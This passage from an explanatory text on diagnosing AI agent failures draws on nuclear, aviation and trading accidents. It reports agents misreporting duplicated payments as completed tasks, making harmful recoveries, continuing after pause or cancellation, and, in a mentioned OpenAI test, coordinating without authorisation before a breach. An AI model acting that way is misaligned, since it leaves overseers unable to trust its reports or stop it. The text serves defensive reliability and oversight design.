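Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising, which worried the operators. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon the remaining water began to boil, and the steam pushed more of it up into the pressuriser, so the level there kept rising while the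 reactor ran short of water.

The crew had two possible readings of what they saw.

| What the crew saw | If the valve had closed | If the valve was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Valve light off | The valve obeyed the command | The valve ignored the command |
| Rising level in the pressuriser | The system has too much water | Steam is pushing water upwards |
| Falling pressure | Hard to explain | Water is escaping |
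| Hot drain pipe below the valve | Leftover heat and an old leak | Hot water is still flowing out |
| Water in the reactor building's sump | A leak somewhere else | The valve's drain tank has overflowed |
| Cooling pumps shaking | The pumps have a fault | The pumps are drawing in steam |

An open valve explains every row of the table, but the operators did not see all the evidence at once. They saw the light and the rising level first, and both matched what they had learned. They also had good reason to discount the hot pipe. One procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but a small leak had kept the pipe close to that temperature even on normal days. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled a reading of around 230°F and expected the pipe to take time to cool after the valve had opened. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, which was harder to explain by the leak or slow cooling.

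More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes, and the printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. The crew also found a real but less important fault: two closed valves had blocked emergency water to the steam generators for eight minutes. This fault did not explain the falling pressure, but it took up the crew's attention.

Shortly after 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether anyone had closed the backup valve below the stuck one. Frederick said in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and in another that the operators tried it because they could think of nothing else. They closed it at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes into the accident. Like OpenAI's staff when they resumed testing on a repaired server, they had fixed one fault without understanding the whole problem, and they did not turn the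 emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By then most of the fuel rods had been damaged, although people nearby received little radiation.

The crew explained each sign separately for more than two hours, which looks like fixation. They may also have lacked the knowledge to do better, since their simulator could not reproduce these conditions and their training had treated a high water level as a sign of plenty of water. Even an open-minded operator won't consider a fault that raises the level while draining the reactor if they don't know such a fault is possible.

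### Shutting down the wrong engine

One accident cannot show how common such misreadings are. Sallee and Gibbons led an industry study that began after a fatal crash at Raleigh-Durham airport in 1994. US investigators had concluded that the pilot wrongly believed an engine had failed. The study collected accidents and serious incidents in which the crew responded badly to a malfunction in one engine that they should have been able to handle. It covered 79 events on jets from 1959 to 1996 and 75 on turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines).

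In 27 of the 79 jet events, the crew shut down or throttled back a working engine. Only two of those 27 ended in an accident. The fatal one, which involved vibration, a smell and disturbed engine airflow, matches the 1989 crash near Kegworth, England. According to DW, the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine after the other malfunctioned, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment.

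Human factors specialists found 218 errors of thought or action in the 79 jet events.

| Stage at which the crew went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 18 | 8% |
| Interpreting it | 81 | 37% |
| Choosing what to do | 47 | 22% |
| Carrying it out | 72 | 33% |

Crews usually noticed that something had happened, so louder alarms would have prevented few of these errors. In 22 events, they acted on one or two striking cues, such as a bang or a vibration, without combining them with the instrument readings. In seven cases, this led them to act on the wrong engine.

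Worldwide, pilots' mishandling of engine faults was causing about three accidents a year in commercial service and two more in training. The accident rate per flight had stayed roughly constant for years even though engines had become much more reliable, so each malfunction had apparently become more likely to end in an accident. Lack of practice could explain this, since Sallee and Gibbons estimated that a pilot would meet fewer than one such malfunction in a career. Operators could lose practice in the same way as agents become more reliable.

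The study included only events that crews had handled badly, so its figures do not give the chance that a crew will misdiagnose a fault. According to the study, crews handle the vast majority of malfunctions correctly. If jets had suffered a hypothetical 10,000 engine malfunctions over those years, the 27 wrong-engine cases would be about one in 370.

In a more recent case, the crew had little time to recover. On 4 February 2015, TransAsia Flight 235, a turboprop, had just taken off from Taipei when the right engine's propeller feathered, meaning its blades turned edge-on to the air and stopped producing thrust. The pilot shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, and 43 of the 58 people on board died, according to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). Eight seconds before the crash, the captain said, "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle" (Chen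 and Jiang, *Pilot in crashed TransAsia flight shut down plane's only working engine*).

That remark leaves open whether the captain believed the left engine had failed, or knew it was the right one and moved the wrong lever. Sallee and Gibbons separate these two errors in their own cases because better diagnosis would prevent only the first. AINonline's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016) reports that Taiwan's investigators blamed the pilots' failure to identify the fault and respond to it properly, along with the airline's poor management and weak oversight by the regulator. The captain had previously failed a simulator check, according to AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure*.

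### Nuclear crews and faults outside the procedures

Accident records leave out the crews who diagnosed the fault correctly, but a simulator can give many crews the same fault and record all of them. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) did this at two American nuclear plants in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They studied whether operators, who follow detailed written procedures in an emergency, still had to diagnose the fault themselves. The researchers designed four emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover and analysed 38 runs.

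In one simulated emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure circuit into a separate cooling system, where a pipe then burst. The procedure told crews to find and isolate the leak but not how. An early alarm pointed to the right system, but it sounded just before the reactor shut down and many other alarms went off. Five of the 11 crews noticed it. All five checked that system's readings, and four of them identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing a worker in the next building, phoned with a strong hint. Another worked it out by tracing where the water could have come from and checking the printed list of alarms, and the sixth never found it.

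Five of the 11 crews began with an implausible explanation, and three of those five later found a better one. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. This agrees with the view, which Roth and colleagues attribute to Reason among others, that a newcomer is more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than the person who made it.

Three cases are weak support for it, though. The crews had four or five members, so if everyone had been equally likely to make the new suggestion, it would have come from someone else 75% to 80% of the time. The chance of this in all three crews would have been 42% to 51%.

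Sticking with a first diagnosis was sometimes the better choice. One crew first diagnosed a leak into the cooling system, which explained all the symptoms, but later concluded that there were two separate leaks. Five other crews kept or refined a plausible first explanation. Requiring every crew to abandon its first diagnosis would have lost those correct answers too.

In another emergency, the first alarms suggested a simple leak inside the reactor building. All nine crews in the analysis realised that there was more to the problem. Five of them did so by checking what else a leak that large would cause, and finding that humidity and pressure in the building had risen less than they should have.

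The same crews then had to find a second leak, into a circuit that cools equipment. Following one procedure, they moved part of that circuit to a backup set of pumps and pipes. The move set off radiation alarms there too, and some crews wrongly concluded that the leak was in the part they had moved. The alarms would have sounded even if the leak was elsewhere, so they didn't support that conclusion. One crew had suspected a component much closer to the real leak but changed its mind after this test. By the end, five of the nine crews had identified the right source.

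The remaining two emergencies included a leaking relief valve of the kind that stuck at Three Mile Island. Most crews found the leak even though they were cooling the reactor, which lowered some of the same readings as the leak did. But in one of these scenarios, two crews first blamed the falling readings on the cooling and decided not to turn on a safety system. Overall, about one crew in ten had trouble finding and dealing with the fault in each scenario.

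### The case against "operator error"

Critics of the phrase "operator error" argue that it reflects hindsight. An investigator who knows that the valve was open can pick the hot drain pipe out of 100 alarms, but the operators had to decide which alarms mattered without knowing that. The critics also argue that blaming the operators diverts attention from the indicator light, which would have misled their replacements too.

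An earlier incident supports the critics. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant was running at only 9% power, so no serious damage followed. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again. When two crews at different plants misread the same signs in the same way, the most likely cause is something they shared, such as the displays or their training.

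But better displays are not a complete answer. Sallee and Gibbons found no clear link between the quality of an aircraft's engine-failure indications and the chance of a wrong response. Their data were too limited to rule one out, especially for turboprops, and they still recommended a review of the instruments. In Roth and colleagues' study, crews at the same plant had the same controls and procedures, yet some found the leak early and others never did. Part of that difference came from chance rather than skill, because the simulator sounded the crucial alarm 30 seconds before the shutdown in some runs and less than ten seconds before it in others.

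Simulator studies also avoid much of the hindsight problem, because the experimenters choose the fault in advance and can judge a crew by the evidence it had. In a study by Roth and colleagues, crews proposed a different route for the leak from the one the researchers had planned. The researchers accepted it as equally good because the evidence fitted both. An investigator who knew only the real cause might have judged the crews' diagnosis to be wrong.

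It is still worth measuring how people diagnose failures, even though the critics are right that a bad outcome does not prove a bad diagnosis. A company could show the same silent agent to several engineers and compare their answers. If nearly all of them misread it in the same way, the company should first examine the signal and the engineers' training. If only a few do, practice or a second opinion would help more.

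### Fresh eyes, stated alternatives and practice

The easiest remedy is to ask someone who has not yet formed a view. At Three Mile Island, the decisive prompt was either a question from a man on the telephone or a suggestion from a supervisor just starting his shift. This doesn't prove that a newcomer will see more, and one who hears the diagnosis first may simply adopt it. An engineer who calls a colleague about a silent refund job should therefore describe what is on the screen before saying what they think happened. The colleague also needs to feel able to disagree. Roth and colleagues describe a supervising operator who asked the rest of the crew for their opinions before departing from the written procedure.

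Stating the alternatives helps when the operator also says what each one predicts. One nuclear crew listed every source that could be filling an overflowing tank and ruled out those with normal readings. That left the faulty cooling system, even though no alarm had pointed to it. For the crashed refund job, the list would be "crashed before paying" and "crashed after paying", and writing it down makes it obvious that another error message will not help decide between them. The nuclear study did not compare crews that listed alternatives with crews that did not, so the evidence for this remedy is a few good examples and the arithmetic of Bayes' rule.

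Practising on injected faults helps people learn to recognise patterns before a real failure, but the practice has to resemble real failures. Sallee and Gibbons found that many flight simulators reproduced engine faults inaccurately or left out the noise and vibration that confuse crews. Pilots mostly practised a sudden loss of power during take-off, while the most common symptom in the jet events was a disturbance of the engine's airflow, which can sound like a cannon. Several pilots said their malfunction was unlike anything they had heard or seen before.

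Practice on live systems can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. The study counted 30 jet accidents during training with a simulated engine failure, almost as many as the 34 accidents it analysed from commercial service. In three of the turboprop events, an instructor throttled back one engine and the student then shut down the other. The study recommended moving this training into simulators. A company that trains its engineers on agent failures should likewise use a copy of the system that cannot send real money.

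Airlines and regulators acted on some of this advice. FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) describes new training texts, videos and more realistic simulator faults based on the 1998 study. A later FAA review of the most severe engine events from 2001 to 2012 still listed crews' responses to malfunctions among the main sources of risk, particularly outside the large airlines. Much of that period came before the new material, so the review is not a fair test of whether the material worked.

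A useful exercise would give engineers several agent faults that produce the same blank row: a crash before paying, a crash after paying and a blocked request. It should also include healthy agents that are just slow. Engineers who practise only on crashes will learn to assume that every silent agent has crashed, as pilots who practised only sudden power loss were unprepared for a bang. The company can then record how often the first diagnosis is wrong and how often the engineer corrects it before acting.

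## Choosing an action when the diagnosis is uncertain

Even an experienced engineer will sometimes have to act before knowing which fault has occurred. Acting on the most probable fault is then a poor choice if missing a less probable one would do far more harm.

### Expected loss

An action's expected loss is the average loss it would cause across all the possible faults, weighted by their probabilities:

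$$E[L(a)] = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{symptom}) \times L(a, c)$$

Here $L(a, c)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the cause is $c$. For a silent refund job, assume that the shop never recovers a duplicate payment of €200, a customer left without an answer costs €30 in complaints and staff time, and looking up the payment service's ledger costs €3. Also assume that agents still working will pay the refund, that the ledger is up to date, and that stopping an agent works.

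Starting a second agent immediately would pay the customer twice in 37 of the 50 cases. In 30 of these, the first agent is still working and will also pay, and in the other 7 it paid before crashing. The expected loss from duplicate payments is 37 ÷ 50 × €200 = €148. The filter would probably block 5 of the other requests again, which adds €3. The table also covers the day a payment outage left 122 jobs silent, assuming the service is working again.

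| Action | Ordinary day | After the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Start a second agent at once | €151 | €62 |
| Wait | €12 | €23 |
| Stop the agent, check the ledger, restart if unpaid | €6 | €4 |

On the ordinary day, waiting leaves 20 customers without an answer and costs twice as much as checking, even though the agent is most likely still working. After the outage, restarting without a check is still the worst choice, because the same 37 customers would be paid twice. This is true even though 66% of the silent jobs crashed before paying, and a restart is the right response to that fault.

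The ranking of the actions depends on their costs. With these figures, checking the ledger before a restart is worth the €3 it costs whenever the chance of a duplicate payment is above 1.5%. If the job sent a reminder email instead, a duplicate might cost almost nothing, and the engineer could reasonably restart it straight away.

### Payments still on their way

A ledger can show that a refund has gone out, but a missing entry doesn't prove that none will, because the agent's request may still be waiting in a queue. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a refund appears, the ledger looks the same whether the request is lost or delayed. Anyone who reliably completes the refund when the request is lost must resend it at some point, and if the original was only delayed and arrives after that, the customer is refunded twice.

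Li also tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first, but they repeated it in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

Waiting before the check works if the longest possible delay is short and known. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% of runs.

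Being able to check sometimes led to worse results. The strongest models repeated about 30% of the actions they could look up but only 13% of those they could not, because in the second case they usually asked a simulated human operator. That operator always knew the truth, but a real engineer with the same ledger would not.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, so the sender doesn't have to know what happened to the first one. For a refund, it works like this:

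1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for this refund and stores it.
2. The harness sends the key with the request. The payment service has not seen it before, so it pays the €200 and saves the result under that key.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the harness sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again.

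This also prevents a duplicate when a request arrives late, because both copies carry the same key. When Li let agents use keys for every action that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

Idempotency keys have limits that can mislead an operator. The payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request made with a key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a server error. An engineer who keeps retrying with the same key could therefore conclude that the service is still down when it has recovered. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old and then treat a repeat as a new request, so retrying Friday's refund on Monday could pay the customer again.

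Preventing a duplicate also doesn't show whether the original action happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions at chosen points, with and without various safeguards. One version had idempotency keys and its own record of actions, but never compared that record with the target system after a crash. It produced no duplicates, but it couldn't establish the outcome in any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action. An engineer in that position can safely retry but can't yet tell the customer whether the money has gone out. Adding the comparison resolved this, but the full set of safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version.

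### When the second attempt is different

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a case from 1 May 2026 in which an outside system triggered an agent's financial rebalancing run. The run started, but a server between the two returned an error, and eight seconds later the outside system sent the identical request again. The developers' fix was to store each sender's exact request for 30 seconds and answer any repeat with the original response. Ordinary software usually repeats a request exactly, but this fix would not catch a repeat from an agent that words its second request differently.

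Agents often write their second attempt from scratch. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied runs in a simulated set of apps where an agent's code had failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. The agent typically rewrote the code and ran it again. They estimated that about a quarter of these recoveries did harm. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their main sample, 20 repeated an action, 4 deleted data and 6 did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Few of the runs used models from 2026, so newer agents may do better.

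Letting the model choose the key is risky, because it may give a second attempt at the same operation a different key. In Li's tests, some agents added "-retry1" to the original key, which turned the repeat into a new payment. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model had to label each operation and software suppressed repeats. Harm occurred in 5 of 17 runs with the software and 6 of 17 without it. The software made little difference because the model kept giving repeated operations new labels.

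Small changes in wording can also affect which action a model chooses. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered models a valid key alongside an unnecessary one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unnecessary key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the valid key every time.

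The harness could calculate the key instead. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) derive it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. This works as long as the harness keeps the key for later attempts. If an engineer starts a new agent an hour later and the harness recalculates the key, the key will be different because the agent and the time have changed, and the payment service won't detect the repeat.

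A key made only from the content of the request has the opposite problem, because it can mistake a necessary action for a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such a key would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have treated necessary actions as repeats, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied. Similarly, if a customer is owed two identical refunds for two broken lamps, the key could block the second.

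A better key identifies the debt being paid. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a proposed system for checking agents' actions before they take effect, gives the example of an agent that tries to charge a deposit twice by changing only the payment provider's key. The system rejects the second charge because it is for the same hotel booking. For the shop, the key could identify the particular lamp and the complaint about it. That key still wouldn't have prevented the €350 refund for the wrong order, because that was a first payment.

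### What each response fixes and destroys

Operators have other options besides waiting and retrying, and each can remove evidence that they will need if their first diagnosis is wrong.

| Response | Faults it can fix | Faults it can worsen | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Slow tool, short outage | Loop, misbehaviour | Logs that expire |
| Retry the request | Lost request, brief overload | Lost confirmation, lasting overload | The first error, if the log keeps only the last |
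| Restart the job | Crash, loop, muddled context | Crash after paying | The agent's context and temporary files |
| Roll back the software | Faulty recent change | Fault in the older version | The state of the failing version |
| Override a block | False alarm | Correct refusal | The original request, if the operator edits it |
| Switch model | Provider outage, weak model | Half-finished action | A fair comparison with the first model |

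Saving a copy first protects much of this evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage, so investigators could still examine it after the rebuild.

A restart also depends on whether the old agent has actually stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls of six open-source agent frameworks, and none fully prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In five of them, an agent that had paused for approval of one action could still carry out another started at the same time. In LangGraph, resuming a paused run could repeat an action from before the pause. Khan used small test programs without a model, so the results show that these problems can happen but don't measure how often. For payments, it would still be prudent to withdraw the old agent's access to the payment tool before checking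 the ledger.

Some software, such as an AWS tool for long-running jobs, reruns an interrupted step by default. AWS recommends changing that setting for card charges so that the step runs at most once. The charge may then never happen, but a missing charge is usually easier to fix than a double one.

Switching models is least safe partway through an action. When the confirmation of an action was lost, the two weaker models in Li's main comparison repeated the action in 18% of runs. A harness that moves an interrupted refund from an overloaded strong model to a cheaper one could therefore increase the chance of paying the refund twice.

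### Retries that keep an overload going

Retrying can help with a single lost request, but it can also keep a whole service down. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) describes a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. If a client got no answer within five seconds, it tried again, up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. Although the server could handle twice that load, it did not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

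The server couldn't recover because its queue was too long. The queue could hold 150 requests, which took the server 15 seconds to work through. By the time it reached a request, the client had given up and sent another, so the server was answering requests that nobody was waiting for. Retries could turn each new request into six, which raised the possible load from 5 to 30 requests a second. When the researchers limited the queue to 35 requests, the server recovered because it could clear the queue in about 3.5 seconds, before clients gave up.

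This can make an engineer abandon a correct diagnosis. If a sale caused the surge and the engineer ends the sale, nothing improves, so the sale no longer looks like the cause. The researchers who named these failures "metastable", quoted in Brooker (2021), treat the feedback loop as the root cause, rather than the trigger. Many triggers can start the same loop, so breaking the loop is more likely to prevent the next outage than removing one trigger.

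Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Engineers recovered from more than half by reducing the load directly, for example by rejecting some requests. An engineer who doesn't suspect a feedback loop is unlikely to try this, because it means deliberately turning customers away from a service that is already failing them.

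Agent systems can retry at several levels. If the payment library, the harness and the model each make three attempts, one refund can produce 27 requests. An engineer who restarts every silent job adds a fourth level. The model may not see the library's retries. When Li added automatic retries of this kind, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Knight Capital's rollback

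On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in an incident that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight had installed new trading code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. A 2005 change had disabled the part that detected when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept buying and selling. It made about four million trades from 212 customer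 orders.

While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. The SEC doesn't record what the staff believed, but the rollback makes sense if they blamed the new code. That would have been a reasonable first guess, since the trouble began on the day the code went into use. Comparing the servers would have given them evidence against it, because the seven with the new code were working.

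Knight also had more direct evidence, because an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the losses whichever code was at fault. Knight would have lost some business, but staying connected cost an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

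### Repairs by agents

Knight's engineers knew what they had changed. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein warned of incidents in which the people called in will not know what changed. Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, who wants AI agents to take over as first responders. Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work and should call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. He has founded a company based on this idea.

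Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. He worries about cases where an agent tries to repair a fault it can't fix and makes it worse. By the time a person joins, the symptoms come from both the original fault and the agent's attempts to fix it, and the agent may still be making changes.

When the shop's payment password expired just as a sale began, an agent might have added servers, cleared the queue and rolled back the previous day's update. An engineer arriving 40 minutes later would then find missing jobs and an old version of the software, neither related to the password. Restoring the update and the queue wouldn't fix the payments, but leaving the agent's changes in place would make the original fault harder to find.

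Hochstein is making a prediction, not describing a past incident. Two findings from simulated tasks give it some support, because an agent that doesn't notice the harm it has done has no reason to call anyone. In Trofimov and Novikov's full sample, the damage from 49 of the 51 harmful recoveries remained at the end of the run. In Li's tests, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as complete 90% of the time.

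These findings don't show that people would do better than agents, and Knight's rollback is an example of people choosing the wrong repair. An agent may also fix a routine fault before an engineer can respond. A company could keep much of that speed by letting agents make only easily reversible changes and requiring them to call a person after one failed repair. That person would need a list of every change and a reliable way to stop the agent from making more.

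### Pausing by default

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, which now page staff at any hour. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can prove within that time that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The rule makes pausing the default. Under it, the responders who let the test continue on 27 June would have had to pause it if the alert counted as severe, because they had traced the alert to the agents and so could not have called it false. It is uncertain whether network scanning in a hacking test would count as severe. OpenAI plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among its triggers, and the agents' message board would fit that description.

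Expected loss shows when pausing is the better default. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is real, $M$ the cost of letting a real case continue and $C$ the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is better when

$$p \times M > (1 - p) \times C$$

If only 4.5% of alerts are real, as with the monitor in the earlier example, $M$ has to be more than about 21 times $C$. Pausing a test may waste some computing time and a few hours, while a break-in at another company could easily do hundreds of times as much harm. For a minor breach of an agent's instructions, the same rule could do more harm than it prevents, so there is good reason to limit it to severe alerts.

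The 30-minute limit is also a compromise, because it gives responders time to clear false alarms but lets the agents keep running meanwhile. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in OpenAI's case, where two weeks passed between the June alert and the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems. But Knight Capital lost about $300 million in half an hour. The time limit should therefore depend on how quickly the damage could grow.

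Needless pauses can also weaken the rule through the cry-wolf effect, if responders start calling alerts false on thin evidence to keep the tests running. OpenAI requires them to establish "conclusively" that an alert is false, but this requirement guards against hasty dismissals only if someone later reviews the dismissed alerts.

Outside a test, pausing may not be the safe choice. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and others in the new one, so staff couldn't rely on either. The company should decide before such a job at which steps an operator can safely pause the agent, because 30 minutes may be too short to work it out during an incident.

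## Designing failure signals that can be told apart

An engineer has to check the ledger before every restart because the failure signal doesn't show whether the money has gone out. The companies that build agents and harnesses can improve that signal.

### The test of a good signal

Faults need different signals only when they require different actions. A refund agent that runs out of memory or loses its network connection before paying needs a restart in either case, so the message "stopped before payment" is enough for both faults. An agent that crashes after paying needs a different message, even if the crash is identical.

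The maintainers of Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, made a change that fits this rule. They merged "invalid argument" and "invalid input data" errors into one category. In both cases, the model can correct its request and try again.

A company can measure how well its signals work by causing known faults in a copy of its system and recording what engineers do. The results form a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true fault and a column for each response. Suppose a shop injects 100 faults in the same proportions as the failed refund jobs in the running example. One group of engineers sees only "failed", while a second group sees "stopped before payment", "paid but not reported" or "blocked by filter". The figures below are invented. In each cell, the first number is for the single message and the second is for the three messages. Correct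 actions are in bold.

| Injected fault | Restart | Record the payment | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash before paying (40) | **24 → 37** | 8 → 1 | 8 → 2 |
| Crash after paying (35) | 21 → 4 | **7 → 29** | 7 → 2 |
| Blocked by a filter (25) | 15 → 2 | 5 → 0 | **5 → 23** |

The first group chose the right action 36 times out of 100. They split their responses in the same proportions for every fault because nothing on the screen distinguished one fault from another. The second group chose correctly 89 times out of 100 and paid 4 customers twice, compared with 21 in the first group.

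Better engineers could hardly have improved the first result. With a single message, the best strategy is to restart every job, which is right 40 times. More generally, the highest share of correct actions that a set of signals allows is

$$\sum_{s} \max_{a} P(\text{signal } s \text{ appears and action } a \text{ is right})$$

The limit on correct responses comes from choosing the action that is most often right for each signal and adding up the results. If all three messages were always accurate, the limit would be 100%. But suppose the harness labelled 4 of the crashes after payment as "stopped before payment" because the confirmation never reached it. The limit would then be 40 + 31 + 25 = 96%. Of the second group's 11 mistakes, 4 came from wrong labels, which the shop has to fix in the harness. The other 7 came from engineers who responded wrongly to a correct label, so clearer wording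 or training might help.

Splitting "stopped before payment" into "out of memory" and "connection lost" would not raise the limit, because both call for a restart. But the developers who later repair the harness need that detail, so it belongs in a second field.

The score depends on which faults the shop injects. If crashes after payment are rarer in live use than in the test, the shop should give that row less weight when it estimates how often engineers will be right. The test should also include healthy but slow agents, since a timeout can label those "failed" too.

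### Four current vocabularies

Every response from Claude carries one of seven stop reasons. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code's harness, adds a result type for the whole run (defined in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates protocol errors from tool errors. Its *Tools* (2026) describes the current version, dated 28 July 2026.

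The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers cases where one agent hands a task to another. Google published it in April 2025, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the nine possible states of a task.

| Vocabulary | Values | Confusion removed | Confusion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's stop reasons | Finished, length limit, context full, chosen stop text, tool call, paused, refusal | A complete reply and a cut-off one | A finished reply and a finished task |
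| Agent SDK result types | Success, turn limit, budget limit, invalid output, error during execution | A finished run and one that hit a limit | A provider failure and a cancelled request |
| MCP errors | Protocol error, tool error | A malformed request and a tool that failed | A mistake by the agent and a broken tool |
| A2A task states | Submitted, working, completed, failed, rejected, cancelled, input required, authentication required, unspecified | A failure and a decision not to do the task | An agent that can't do the task and one that won't |

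When Claude uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, Anthropic stops the loop after ten rounds by default and returns the stop reason `pause_turn` to mark the response as paused. Anthropic instructs developers to send the response back so that Claude can continue. A harness that ignored the stop reason could deliver half-finished research as the final answer, a mistake that is easy to overlook.

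The Agent SDK's "error during execution" is a poor failure signal because it covers both a failure of the provider's interface and a cancelled request. An engineer might reasonably retry after an interface failure, but after a cancellation they should find out who cancelled the job and why.

Even an accurate result type can lead to the wrong action. Suppose a refund agent is limited to three turns, and uses one to look up the order, one to read the policy and one to make the payment. It has no turn left for its final message, so the run ends with a "turn limit" error. An engineer who assumes the refund was not made and restarts the job with a higher limit will pay the customer twice.

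A crash can look like a job that never began. According to Anthropic, the result after a session crash has an empty stop reason, and its cost fields may be set to zero. According to an earlier Anthropic guide, the stop reason is also empty when an error occurs before the first request. An engineer who sees no stop reason and no cost might conclude that the agent did nothing, even if it had already sent money.

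The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides errors into two kinds, mainly by who can fix them. Protocol errors include unknown tools and malformed requests, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. Tool errors are meant to help the model correct itself, and include invalid dates, broken business rules and failures of an outside service. MCP's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, explains that the library converts almost anything that goes wrong inside a tool into a tool error. An expired password, which a person has to renew, and a wrong order number, which the agent can correct, would therefore both be reported as tool errors, and only the wording of the message would tell them apart.

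For long jobs, MCP has an extension that gives each task a status. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* reserves "failed" for protocol errors, so if the tool runs and reports that the bank rejected the refund, the task's status is "completed". A dashboard that counted only failed tasks would therefore miss every refund the bank rejected. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes this as a clearer separation between two kinds of error, which it is for a programmer, because the request did receive an answer.

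A2A's states come closest to what an operator needs. "Input required" and "authentication required" separate an agent that is waiting for someone from one that is working, so a hidden approval request should no longer look like a slow agent. "Rejected" separates a decision not to proceed from a breakdown, but it doesn't show whether the agent lacks a needed ability or objects to the request. Trying another agent might be right in the first case but not the second. The operator often can't find out which case applies because, as Ghumare notes, A2A hides the other agent's tools, memory and model.

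None of the four vocabularies has a value for an action that may already have taken effect. A2A's "unspecified" covers a task in an unknown state, but Ghumare explains that it exists because the data format requires a zero value. The shop therefore has to add its own label, such as "payment unconfirmed, check ledger". That label could cover crashes before and after payment, because checking the ledger is the first step in either case. It could also have prevented the 4 duplicate payments in the example, because the harness would no longer have had to assume an outcome.

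### Heartbeats, progress reports and outside checks

A label describes a job that has stopped. While a job is running, an operator can use heartbeats, progress reports and outside checks. A progress report shows whether the task is advancing, and an outside check shows whether the intended effect has happened, for example by looking up the refund in the payment service's ledger.

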